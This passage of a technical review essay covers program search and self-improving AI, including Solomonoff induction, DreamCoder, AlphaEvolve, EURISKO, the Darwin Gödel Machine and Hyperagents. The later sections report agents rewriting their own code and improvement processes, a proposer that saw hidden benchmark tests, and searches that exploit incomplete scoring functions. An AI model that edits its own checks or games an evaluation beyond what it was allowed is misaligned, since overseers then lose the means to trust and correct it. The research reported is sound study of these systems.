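But the 3.32-bit bound comes entirely from the 10% weight on KT, not from the preference for short programs. A mixture that kept that weight and split the rest equally among all 177,591 programs would also meet it. Without KT, even the length-weighted mixture would have no such bound, because it gives zero probability to any sequence that none of its programs produces. The test mainly detects models that are overconfident about a pattern in a sequence that has none. That is a weakness in a system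 meant to discover rules, but it is a different weakness from ignoring simplicity.

A second test checked whether any weighted mixture of the 177,591 programs could produce a model's predictions. No mixture could in 80 of 91 runs, and in the other 11 the server's own variation was too large to tell. This standard is also demanding, because a sensible predictor should leave some probability for sequences outside the class, and a model that does so fails the test.

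A third measurement tests simplicity more directly by tracking how a model's loss grows with the length of the program behind the sequence. A score of 0 matches the length-weighted mixture, and 1 matches KT. Scores in the Qwen3.5 family fell from 1.42 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.08 at 27 billion, which looks like progress towards Solomonoff's weighting. In the gemma-4 family, they rose from 0.70 at 2 billion to 1.63 at 31 billion. Further training to follow instructions or to reason made little difference in the two families where the researchers could isolate its effect.

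Zenil and colleagues give strong reasons to be cautious about these readings. They kept only the probabilities of the three digits and rescaled them to sum to one, which for one model meant discarding up to 83% of its probability. Outside the gemma family, a model's position on the simplicity scale closely followed how much they had discarded, and the three models that settled had the most probability discarded. The results also depended on the format of the digits. With a space after each digit, the Qwen3.5 models from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters no longer showed a decline, and the 12-billion-parameter gemma model moved from 2.47 to −1.74. The researchers therefore claim no effect of size in either direction and limit their conclusions to these models as digit predictors in this format.

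### The case that language models approximate Solomonoff induction

The opposing view starts from the fact that, when each training sequence comes from a source drawn at random, the predictor with the lowest average log-loss is the mixture of those sources, weighted by how often each occurs. If random programs generate the sequences, that mixture is a version of Solomonoff's. Grau-Moya and colleagues built such a training set by running random programs in a seven-instruction language for up to 1,000 steps each. Their networks predicted the outputs well, larger ones did better, and the Transformers transferred some of this skill to tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. In a separate test, the largest Transformer matched context-tree weighting on sources for which that method is provably optimal.

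The same Transformers were trained on sequences of 256 symbols and failed on sequences of 1,024. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks have Solomonoff's universality, but they suggest that language models' ability to learn from a few examples may be a sign of a "rough approximation" to it.

In *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, Young and Witbrock (2024) hypothesise that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction, and they list evidence on both sides. Networks can in principle imitate any program, which supports the hypothesis. However, training finds simple procedures much more readily than ones that need a large memory, and real networks have limited memory. Transformers may therefore be closer to a mixture of simpler machines than to a mixture of all programs.

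Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, support a stronger claim with a construction. They use a trained language model to compress a string, then treat the compressed string and its decoding instructions as a program that outputs the original. The better the model predicts the string, the shorter this program is. The weights of all such programs sum to at most M(x), and training raises this sum. As Zenil and colleagues point out, a rising lower bound need not be close to M(x), and a later version of the construction assumes that it is.

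A small independent test supports the optimists to some extent. The forum post *LLM in context learning as approximating Solomonoff* describes a one-week project that tested GPT-2 models on 10,000 binary sequences generated by random programs. Although GPT-2 had been trained on ordinary text, every version predicted the sequences far better than statistical models that use only the last few symbols. Larger versions were not consistently better, and the project did not establish whether the models were approximating Solomonoff induction or doing something else that happened to work.

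These results conflict less than they seem to, because that test averages over sequences while the comparison with KT uses each model's worst sequence. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) prove how much average and worst-case performance can differ. Suppose the ideal mixture gives a certain opening a probability of one in a million, and a predictor copies the mixture except that it guesses blindly for the 10,000 symbols after that opening. Its average log-loss rises by at most 0.01 bits. But in an environment that always starts with that opening, its predictions for those 10,000 symbols use nothing it has learned. More generally, if a predictor's average log-loss is η bits above the mixture's, its average squared prediction error rises by at most about 0.69η, but in a single environment with prior weight w the increase can be on the order of η/w.

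That matters for self-revision, because a system exploring new designs or unfamiliar physics looks for rules that were rare in its training data. Li and Teng show that giving rare cases a larger share of the training data tightens the guarantee for them, but this requires knowing which cases are rare.

Both camps accept that a neural network could learn something like a bounded program search. They disagree about where the preference for short programs comes from and whether today's models have it. Zenil and colleagues argue that it cannot come from likelihood training alone, which rewards a model for matching whatever data it is given. In Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiments the preference came from the random programs, and in Wan and Mei's construction it came from the coding scheme. Zenil and colleagues' argument about the training objective is sound, but a model also learns from its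 data. Human text contains a great deal of code, mathematics and science that people produced by looking for compact rules. How much of that preference a model picks up is an empirical question, and the measurements on digit strings are too sensitive to format to answer it.

### Four ways to miss the right program

Zenil and colleagues distinguish four ways program search fails, each with a different remedy. In a representation failure, the language has no concise program for the rule. For example, in the sequence 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1, each run of zeros is one longer than the last. None of the 177,591 programs can continue it correctly forever, because each either remembers at most two digits or repeats a block of at most five. The remedy is a language that can count, rather than more computing time.

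A budget failure occurs when the right program exists but exceeds the limit on length or running time, as "repeat 010" did at 8 bits. More computing power fixes this, but the amount needed grows quickly because each extra bit of length can double the number of programs to try.

An identification failure occurs when the search can reach several programs that fit all the evidence, so the evidence can't determine which one is correct. The system then needs another observation, preferably one for which those programs predict different results. Such failures were probably common in the fixed-evidence experiment, where even the best method recovered only 18 of 48 targets.

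The last kind is a failure of search or verification. A computer can run through 177,591 programs, but there are about a trillion 40-bit strings, and useful programs are usually much longer than 40 bits. Practical systems therefore try only a selection, often one suggested by a language model, and may never try the right program. They may also accept a wrong program because the test was too weak. For example, a rule that adds numbers block by block and ignores carries would pass any test containing only sums without carries, such as 1133 + 2244.

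## How do program synthesis systems build up their own abilities?

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of programs from examples, goals or specifications. A 40-bit program that no search would reach can become a 10-bit program once the programming language has a word for its longest part. Some synthesis systems use their own past solutions to decide which words to add. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that does this in eight areas, from editing text to drawing pictures.

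### How DreamCoder extends its language

DreamCoder starts with a small set of basic operations and usually 100 to 200 training tasks. A typical task is a handful of examples, such as several lists and their sorted versions. The system then cycles through three phases. In the wake phase, it searches for programs that reproduce the examples, starting with those that a neural network rates most likely. In the abstraction phase, it looks for fragments that recur across the solutions and adds them to its library as named functions. In the dreaming phase, it trains the network to predict from a task's examples which functions will be useful. A hundred or so solved tasks are too few for this training, so DreamCoder invents half of the training problems by running random programs built from its library. It then solves these problems with the same kind of search it uses in the wake phase, and the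 network learns to predict the programs that the search finds.

The abstraction phase chooses the library L that minimises

−log₂ P(L) + Σₓ min [−log₂ P(x|ρ) − log₂ P(ρ|L)],

where the sum runs over the tasks x, and the minimum over the ways ρ of rewriting the program that solved each task. For tasks with input and output examples, P(x|ρ) is 1 if the program reproduces them and 0 otherwise, so a wrong program has infinite cost. The other two terms are lengths in bits: the length of the library and the length of each solution in the new language. A new function is worth adding if it shortens the solutions by more than the length of its own definition.

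One function that DreamCoder discovers in this way is *map*, which applies an operation to every element of a list. Suppose that the language has 16 symbols that take 4 bits each, and that three programs double, square or subtract one from every number in a list. Each program has eight symbols. Six step through the list and are the same in all three programs, and the other two specify the operation. Defining these six symbols as *map* takes 24 bits. The language then has 17 symbols at 4.09 bits each, but each program needs only three symbols, so the total falls from 96 bits to about 61.

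| Programs that use the fragment | Total length without *map* | Total length with *map*, including its definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 bits | 36.3 bits |
| 2 | 64 bits | 48.5 bits |
| 3 | 96 bits | 60.8 bits |

Counting its own definition, the new function shortens the code overall only if at least two programs use it. It also shortens later searches for programs that use it. A blind search for a program that halves every number would have to choose among 16⁸, or about 4.3 billion, eight-symbol strings in the old language, but only 17³ = 4,913 three-symbol strings in the new one. Tasks that don't need *map* become harder, since an eight-symbol solution is now one of about 7 billion strings. Ellis and colleagues describe the difficulty of search as roughly breadth (the number of plausible choices at each step) to the power of depth (the length of the program). Library functions reduce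 depth but increase breadth, and the neural network reduces breadth again by ruling out most of the choices.

Real solutions rarely share a fragment so visibly. DreamCoder had to rewrite its first programs for doubling and for subtracting one before the common part appeared, and there were about 10¹⁴ ways to rewrite them. Listing them all would take centuries. DreamCoder instead stores shared parts only once, so all the rewritten versions fit in a structure with about a million nodes, which it can compute in minutes.

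On list problems, DreamCoder first learned a function that filters a list, then used it to build one that finds the largest element, and used that to build one that finds the nth largest. It then sorted lists by taking the largest number, the second largest and so on. The sorting program has five function calls, and DreamCoder found it in less than ten minutes. The same program has 32 calls in the starting language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would need more than 10⁷² years to find it. On 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition, DreamCoder solved 3.7% within ten minutes before learning and 79.6% after.

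### What changes when the library grows

DreamCoder revises itself when it adds functions to its library, because they remain available after the tasks that produced them and change both the language it writes programs in and which programs it tries next. Unlike the weight edits that Fan and colleagues studied, each revision can also build on earlier ones, as the sorting function built on the filtering function.

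The new functions don't let DreamCoder express anything it couldn't express before, because each of them expands into the original operations. They fix budget failures, in which the right program exists but is too long to find, though not representation failures. If the original operations can't express counting, no library built from them can either.

Ellis and colleagues also tested versions of the system without the abstraction phase or without the neural network. On drawing and on building towers from blocks, the full system learned to solve nearly all the held-out tasks, while none of the alternatives got beyond 60%. All had the same tasks to check their programs against, so better testing can't explain the difference. The results are good evidence that reusable functions help, and that they work best alongside a network whose weights nobody can read. They are weaker evidence for the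 representation claim as a whole, because every method in the comparison wrote programs.

### Do newer systems reuse what they store?

Many newer systems have a language model write functions and store them for later use, which Ren and colleagues class as a change to the scaffold. These systems often become more accurate. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examines whether reuse explains the improvement in two mathematics systems. LEGO-Prover writes proofs for the proof checker Isabelle and stores lemmas, proved statements that can serve as steps in other proofs. TroVE writes Python programs to answer word problems and stores helper functions.

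LEGO-Prover learned more than 20,000 lemmas. In the published records of its successful proofs, only 1,233 of them were in the model's prompt when it wrote a final proof, and just one appeared word for word in two proofs. Matching lemmas by name alone, to allow for small edits, raised that number to six. TroVE had no published records, so it had to be run again. In the new run, it ended up with 15 functions and, across 3,201 questions, reused two of them in correct solutions: a test for prime numbers twice and a test for perfect squares once.

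They then made reuse impossible. A version of LEGO-Prover with a separate library for each problem solved only one problem fewer than the original, out of 12. TroVE normally makes 15 attempts at each question, five of them with a stored function, and takes the most common answer. When it made all 15 attempts without stored functions, accuracy rose in three of four subjects, for example from 25.8% to 29.0% in number theory, and fell slightly in geometry. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues think the original gains came mainly from retrying failed steps in LEGO-Prover and from voting over many attempts in TroVE.

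The counts are convincing, but they only cover direct reuse. A stored lemma could also help as an example to imitate, and the evidence against this in LEGO-Prover comes from just two runs on 12 problems. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also suspect that TroVE's test questions have too little in common for a library to help beyond what Python's standard libraries already provide. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) studied LEGO-Prover in more depth in *LLM Library Learning Fails* and remained sceptical. They want researchers to observe how a system uses its library and to give rival methods the same amount of computation.

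Agents in simulated worlds repeat tasks more often than systems that answer mathematics questions do. In 2023, Guanzhi Wang and colleagues presented an early example, Voyager, which played the game Minecraft. It set its own intermediate goals and stored routines as code, but never deleted any routines. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared Voyager with their own system, SpeedRunner, in *Better, Faster, Stronger*. After every ten episodes, a coding agent in SpeedRunner searches the records for failures and repeated behaviour, then adds, rewrites or deletes functions.

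In Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft, Huang and colleagues counted the links between stored functions, where a link means that one function calls another. SpeedRunner's library contained 14.9% of all possible links and Voyager's contained 0.05%. This measure favours small libraries. If every function calls exactly one other, the figure is 11% for ten functions and 0.1% for a thousand.

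The amount of text SpeedRunner generates is better evidence of reuse. In BabyAI, a simulated grid where an agent follows instructions, SpeedRunner eventually generated about an eighth as much text per episode as an agent without memory. It also succeeded almost every time, compared with about 67% for the other agent. That is hard to explain unless SpeedRunner was calling stored functions instead of working out each step again.

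### Are skills better stored as programs or as text?

An agent can also store a skill as a note for the model to read and follow. Since a note and a program can describe the same procedure, comparing them tests the representation claim more directly than most experiments do.

*Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* compares three agents on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on simulated websites. Using the same language model, an agent without stored skills completed 32.7% of the tasks, one with text notes 36.3%, and one with tested programs 40.4%. But unlike the notes, the programs had passed a test and the agent could run them. An experiment on the shopping tasks helps to separate the effects of these two differences.

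| Stored skill | Tested before storage | What the agent does with it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | No | Reads it | 32.6% |
| Program | Yes | Reads it | 36.4% |
| Text version of a program | Yes | Reads it | 39.0% |
| Program | Yes | Runs it | 40.1% |

Most of the gain seems to come from testing. Notes made from tested programs beat untested notes by 6.4 points, while running the programs added only 1.1 points, which is probably two or three tasks. Testing may not account for all 6.4 points, because converting programs into notes may also have removed irrelevant detail. The agent did worse with programs it could only read than with their text versions, partly because it kept trying to call the programs.

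For the test, the system cut every step after the last call to a new program, because otherwise a retry could succeed by repeating the known answer. Programs suit this kind of test because running one shows what it does, whereas an agent with a note might succeed without following it. But a language model judged whether each retry had succeeded, so the test wasn't fully independent.

In the best-controlled comparison so far, agents did better with skills written as text notes than with skills written as Python functions. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on 809 long tasks that involved using apps, handling office documents and analysing data. The agents wrote one skill after each task or after each subtask, in one of the two formats. The instructions for writing skills were otherwise the same, and every agent retrieved five skills at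 a time by the same method.

| Each skill covers | No stored skills | Text | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole task | 22.1% | 20.9% | 18.0% |
| One subtask | 24.8% | 26.7% | 25.3% |

Skills that covered whole tasks made the agents worse, whether written as text or as programs, while skills that covered subtasks helped. Agents scored higher with text than with programs, by 2.9 points for whole tasks and 1.4 points for subtasks, although the 95% intervals overlap in both comparisons.

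This is evidence against a general advantage for programs, but a single model accounts for about half of the gap in each row. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 27.3% to 1.0% on the app tasks with whole-task programs. Nemotron-Super-120B scored 12.7 points lower on the office tasks when it stored subtask skills as programs instead of text. Gemini-3.1-Pro, the strongest model overall, did better with subtask programs than with subtask text on two of the three benchmarks, by 5.1 points on the app tasks and 2.7 on the office tasks.

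Feng and colleagues also kept every program that loaded, without checking whether it worked. So in their study untested programs did slightly worse than untested text, while on WebArena tested programs did better than untested text. The two studies suggest that testing matters more than format.

Programs have a clearer advantage in how much text the agent must generate. Huang and colleagues compared SpeedRunner with an agent that revised its own written instructions after each batch of episodes. SpeedRunner generated less text in all three environments. It also succeeded more often in BabyAI and Crafter, and about equally often in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science. The difference in format may not be the only cause, because SpeedRunner could also use code to analyse its past episodes and the other agent could not.

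A program has to do more than repeat fixed text to have this advantage. In *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026), 10 of the 26 stored programs for web search only inserted a fixed reminder into the model's context, and adding such programs to the others had small and mixed effects. The gains came from programs that changed the agent's actions or computed their message from the current situation.

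None of these experiments directly tests the representation claim, because none includes an agent that learned the same skills only in its weights. Even a written note is fairly explicit, since a reader can check and edit its steps, although a computer can't run it as it stands.

### Evolving programs with a language model

Evolutionary program search keeps a population of programs, changes the better ones and retains the new versions that score well. In FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2024, a language model proposed the changes. FunSearch worked on a single function of at most 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of proposals. AlphaEvolve, its successor at Google DeepMind, can change hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of proposals, according to Novikov, Vũ and colleagues in *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

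The user supplies a complete program, which can be very crude, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores any version. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. It draws a parent program, and several others as inspiration, from a database of earlier versions and their scores.
2. It puts them into a prompt with instructions and any background that the user has supplied.
3. A language model proposes edits, usually as passages to find and new passages to replace them.
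4. The system applies the edits and scores the result, with easy tests first so that bad programs fail cheaply.
5. It adds promising programs to the database with their scores.

Selection also has to preserve variety, or the search would keep refining one idea. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that only top-ranked correct programs return to the database, and that selection balances their scores against how much they differ in features such as length and complexity.

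AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, with real or complex entries, using 48 multiplications of numbers. The ordinary method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a 4 × 4 matrix as a 2 × 2 matrix of blocks and using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49.

AlphaEvolve found this method indirectly, by improving a program that searches for multiplication methods. It started with a standard program that adjusts numbers step by step, and made 15 changes to it. Some added random noise to widen the search, and one penalised values that were not whole or half numbers. The scoring function ran each version, rounded the values so that the method would be exact, and recorded the fewest multiplications that version achieved. Anyone can check with algebra that the final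 method works for every possible pair of matrices.

Novikov and colleagues call this the first improvement on Strassen in this setting in 56 years. They add that other methods use fewer than 49 multiplications but don't work recursively on larger matrices. The small saving grows with recursion, reaching about 10% of the multiplications for two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices. AlphaEvolve also improved the best known count for 13 other combinations of matrix sizes. On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

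Most of these results, such as a better way to multiply matrices, leave AlphaEvolve itself unchanged. As an exception, Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve sped up the training of Google's Gemini models, which it runs on, by improving a kernel (a low-level routine) that multiplies matrices. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* puts the gain at 23% for the kernel and 1% for the whole training run. The 23% is an average improvement over earlier rules designed by experts, according to *Google's AlphaEvolve uses LLMs and evolutionary code to solve complex math*. The two figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time. The saving makes the next model slightly cheaper to train, but not necessarily more capable.

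Later work has extended the method. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) cites new results, found with AlphaEvolve, on how hard it is to approximate the best solution to problems such as the travelling salesman problem. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

### What the automatic score contributes

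Explicit programs seem to help AlphaEvolve. It can evolve an answer directly, as a string of symbols, or evolve a program that constructs or searches for the answer. Novikov and colleagues found evolving a program surprisingly effective. They suspect that short construction programs suit highly symmetric problems, while specialised search programs suit less symmetric ones.

AlphaEvolve's programs come from a language model with fixed weights, and the system does better with a stronger model. Automatic scoring lets it tolerate the model's mistakes, because a bad proposal wastes only the time needed to reject it. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the need for an automatic score rules out tasks that require experiments by hand. AlphaEvolve can use a language model to score qualities that are hard to measure with code, such as simplicity, but that part of the score is then less independent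 of the model that proposes the programs.

Writing a good score can be much of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the hidden constraints and rewards that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. If a score leaves out one of these constraints, the search can favour programs that violate it.

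## What changes when agents rewrite their own code?

AlphaEvolve mostly improves programs that play no part in its own search. An agent that edits the code it runs on can make its next edit easier, but it can also break its ability to make any more edits. Researchers ran into this problem decades before language models could write code.

### Why AM's edits made mathematical sense

AM (Automated Mathematician) was a program that Douglas Lenat built in the 1970s to explore elementary mathematics. Lenat writes in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977) that it started with about a hundred very incomplete concepts from set theory and 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for deciding what to try next. In an hour it rediscovered hundreds of common concepts, including the natural numbers, and theorems such as unique factorisation.

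AM represented its concepts as short pieces of Lisp code and found new ones by editing that code. One concept was a test for whether two lists are equal. Two empty lists passed, and two longer lists passed if their first elements matched and the remaining lists were equal. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) reports that AM generalised this test by removing the requirement that the first elements match, so that it accepted any two lists of the same length. Another heuristic then searched for a standard form that would make any two lists of the same length equal, and found one by replacing every element with the symbol T, so that T, T, T could stand for three. Lenat named these lists "Numbers".

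Lenat argues in *EURISKO* (1983) that AM's edits to Lisp code often worked because Lisp has close ties to mathematics. Removing a condition or composing two functions tended to turn one useful mathematical concept into another. AM eventually stalled because it could not find new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Lenat expected that it could learn them in the same way, by treating heuristics as one more subject to explore. But the edits that had worked on mathematical concepts almost always turned good heuristics into useless or harmful ones.

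Lenat therefore designed a language for EURISKO in which small edits to a heuristic would usually make sense. Each heuristic was a set of entries in dozens of "slots", such as its conditions and its actions, rather than one large block of code. One of EURISKO's rules says that if a topic has more than four times as many pending tasks as the average topic, the program should try to split it into about three. Changing "four" to "six" or "three" to "two" gives another rule that could be worth trying. A random change to an equivalent block of Lisp might just as easily produce a rule that never applied.

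Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), concluded that representation has a crucial role in forming theories. Their explanation supports a narrower claim, that explicit structure is not enough unless the language also makes useful revisions easy to reach from what the system already has. AM's mathematical concepts and heuristics were both explicit and executable, but small edits worked well only on the concepts.

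The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies to explain its successes and failures. Some of AM's best results also seem to depend less on Lisp. Haase describes how AM found the prime numbers by identifying factorisations that are pairs and then collecting the numbers that have them. It arrived at Goldbach's conjecture by restricting addition to primes and finding that the results were the even numbers. These steps combine whole concepts, so they might have worked in any language that could express them.

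Haase blames part of AM's failure on concepts that the program could not build on. Its heuristic for producing numbers recognised only a few ways of grouping lists, which Lenat had fixed in advance. The output had no structure for the heuristic to work on again, and AM used the heuristic only once. Haase's own program, CYRANO, represents the number five as the class of all lists with five elements. He expected CYRANO to be able to group such classes in turn later, but it had not yet done so.

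EURISKO could also edit the code that chose its topics, tasks and heuristics. Lenat reports that these edits always led to bugs, which he attributed partly to the program's inadequate grasp of programming. Narrower corrections worked better. Each heuristic was supposed to have a quick test of whether it might apply and a slower test of whether it really did. EURISKO recorded running times, so it could detect when a new heuristic's "quick" test was the slower one, which happened many times.

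### Why small revisions are easier to test

Researchers studying self-revision usually start with a proposed change and ask whether the agent can determine that it is beneficial and safe. In *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016) object that this leaves out the more important questions of how the agent finds a change to propose and how anyone could build a system able to evaluate it.

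When an agent rewrites its own code, keeping changes small makes it easier to find faults and keep the changes that work. Suppose an agent makes ten independent changes, each with a 10% chance of breaking something. If it tests all ten together, the test passes only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and a failure doesn't show which change was responsible. If it tests each change separately, it can keep nine of the ten on average.

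Testing changes separately can miss problems that arise only when the changes interact, and ten changes form 45 possible pairs. Small improvements are also hard to detect from an overall score. An agent that solves half of all possible tasks will typically score about 6.5 percentage points too high or too low on a sample of 60. Reliably detecting a two-point improvement would take about 10,000 tasks for each version, if the two versions attempted different tasks.

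Code often avoids this problem because developers can test its parts separately. For example, they can easily check whether a tool replaces the right lines in a file without measuring how many programming problems the whole agent solves. Edits to a weight matrix, like those in Fan and colleagues' experiments, allow no comparable local test. This gives explicit structure a practical advantage but doesn't prove that it is necessary. Developers can also give a neural network separate components, such as small adapters, and test the network with and without each one.

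### How the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its agents

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replace the proofs that the original Gödel machine required with tests on programming problems. Their system works as follows:

1. It keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains a single simple one. This agent can run shell commands, and it can view or overwrite files only as a whole.
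2. It draws a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few working descendants of their own.
3. OpenAI's o1 model diagnoses a weakness. It reads the parent's code, the log of a task that the parent failed, the attempted solution, and the benchmark's hidden tests with their results. It then proposes one general improvement.
4. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes this improvement into its own Python code, which produces a new agent.
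5. The new agent tries ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to a larger set, and on one of the two benchmarks the best agents try 200 tasks.
6. The archive keeps every new agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

For an agent that solves a fraction α of its tasks and has n working children, the chance of selection is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

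When neither agent has children, one that solves 50% of tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves 20%. Once the stronger agent has ten working children and the weaker one still has none, the weaker one is slightly more likely to be chosen. The system therefore returns to agents that a search for the highest score would have abandoned. In one run, the best agent's ancestors included two versions that scored lower than their own parents.

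The agent's edits to its own code improved both its tools and its working methods. It could now view selected lines and replace a particular piece of text. It also began to make several attempts at a problem and use a second model to choose the best one.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems in Python projects, and the team used a version with tasks that people had confirmed were solvable. Polyglot consists of tasks in several programming languages. On SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did both the editing and the tasks, and the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, Claude did the editing and OpenAI's o3-mini did the tasks. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark.

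### How much of the gain came from self-editing?

To find out, Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced versions. In one, the original agent made all the edits, so improvements in coding never helped with later edits. Another had no archive and always continued from the latest agent that could still edit code. The third always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent, much as Robeyns and colleagues' coding agent does.

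| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Parent is always the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

With an editor that never improved, agents still made about three-fifths of the full gain on each benchmark. Much of the progress therefore came from repeatedly changing and testing agents, which does not require an agent to edit itself. The remaining ten or eleven points are evidence that better agents were also better editors. On Polyglot, the difference is unlikely to be pure luck, since three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

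A more direct measure is how often an edit left the new agent able to edit code. Over 80 iterations on SWE-bench, this happened 51.3% of the time in the full system and 32.5% of the time when the original agent made every edit. Even in the full system, nearly half of the edits produced an agent that could no longer edit code. EURISKO's edits to its control code had the same weakness, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive lets it discard a broken agent and continue from an earlier one.

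The archive might have collected only tricks that suit one benchmark, especially because o1 saw the hidden tests when it proposed improvements. To check, Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested each evolved agent on the benchmark that had not been used to develop it. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the starting agent's 14.2%. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the starting agent. Some of the improvement was clearly general, but the second result suggests that much of it was not.

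The system could not change the weights of its models, and people had fixed the rules for keeping agents and choosing parents. The diagnosis step, which turned logs into proposals for improvement, was also fixed, although the agents could become better at carrying out those proposals.

### Can an agent improve the way it improves?

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that an agent that gets better at solving coding tasks usually also gets better at editing its own code. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that getting better at writing poetry does not help an agent edit its code in this way.

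Their system combines a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies the program, including its own code, in one editable program. The meta agent receives earlier versions and their test results and chooses what to change, without a separate diagnosis from o1. The system keeps the archive, and in the main experiments people still set the rules for choosing parents and scoring agents.

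On Polyglot, this extra freedom made little difference compared with the original system, whose diagnosis step was designed for coding. Over five runs, the median score rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark, which is close to the original system's results.

Tasks outside coding showed a clearer difference. In paper review, agents predicted whether machine-learning conferences had accepted a paper. In robotics, they wrote a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour while it learns. During the search, the function had to teach the robot to walk forward. In the final test, the agents had to write a new function that would teach it to raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median scores on held-out tests, where 1 is a perfect score for paper review.

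| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagent system | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The original system's ability to improve code did not carry over to these tasks without further engineering. The hyperagents did well, although their lead over the version adapted by hand was not statistically significant on either task. Still, they reached at least a similar level without people redesigning the improvement process for each task. The hyperagents' robots nearly always learned to jump, while those of the hand-adapted system often just stood tall.

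The starting score of zero exaggerates the improvement in paper review. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format. If accepted and rejected papers are equally common, random guesses in the right format would score about 0.5. Much of the rise to 0.710 may therefore come from learning to use that format.

### Do better improvement methods carry over?

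Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the meta agents had learned something general about making improvements. They took hyperagents from the runs on paper review and robotics and gave them a new task, grading solutions to math olympiad problems. They kept each meta agent fixed and allowed it 50 attempts to produce a better task agent.

The median improvement was zero with the original meta agent and 0.630 with the transferred hyperagents. The researchers then transferred the two roles separately. A transferred meta agent paired with the original task agent improved the score by 0.620, while a transferred task agent paired with the original meta agent improved it by only 0.100. Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, the code that makes improvements. Transferring agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine in the same way produced a median improvement of zero.

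Some of the transferred code is easy to read. One hyperagent had written a program that records each version's score and compares recent averages with earlier ones. Another addition was a memory for explanations and plans. According to one note on paper review, version 55 was the most accurate, at 63%, but rejected too many papers, while version 64 was better balanced, at 61%. The note's recommendation was to combine their strengths. Version 66 overcorrected, according to a later note, accepting 94% of papers while its accuracy fell to 52%. The next revision set clearer grounds for rejection.

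Those notes are explicit hypotheses that the next round of tests can contradict, so the process is much like a mechanism-seeking loop. This process supports the representation claim more directly than the scores do, because people can see the system choosing its next change based on an explanation of an earlier failure. But the hypotheses come from a neural network, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did not separately measure how much the notes helped, so a meta agent might have done nearly as well with the scores alone.

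The original task agent also got the answer format wrong in mathematics grading, so it again started with a score of zero. The experiment therefore partly measures whether a meta agent can find and fix this fault within 50 attempts. A longer comparison gave meta agents 200 iterations and let them edit themselves. Systems that began with transferred hyperagents reached 0.640, and those that began with the original agent reached 0.610. The difference was not statistically significant. The transferred methods gave agents a faster start, but there is little evidence that they raised the scores agents could eventually reach.

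The gain was smaller when the starting system was stronger. When the researchers combined a transferred meta agent with ProofAutoGrader, an existing grading system, 200 iterations raised the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. Its average grading error hardly changed, falling from 0.178 to 0.175. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their experiments do not establish that self-improvement can accelerate or continue without limit.

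### Does the ability sit in the code or in the model?

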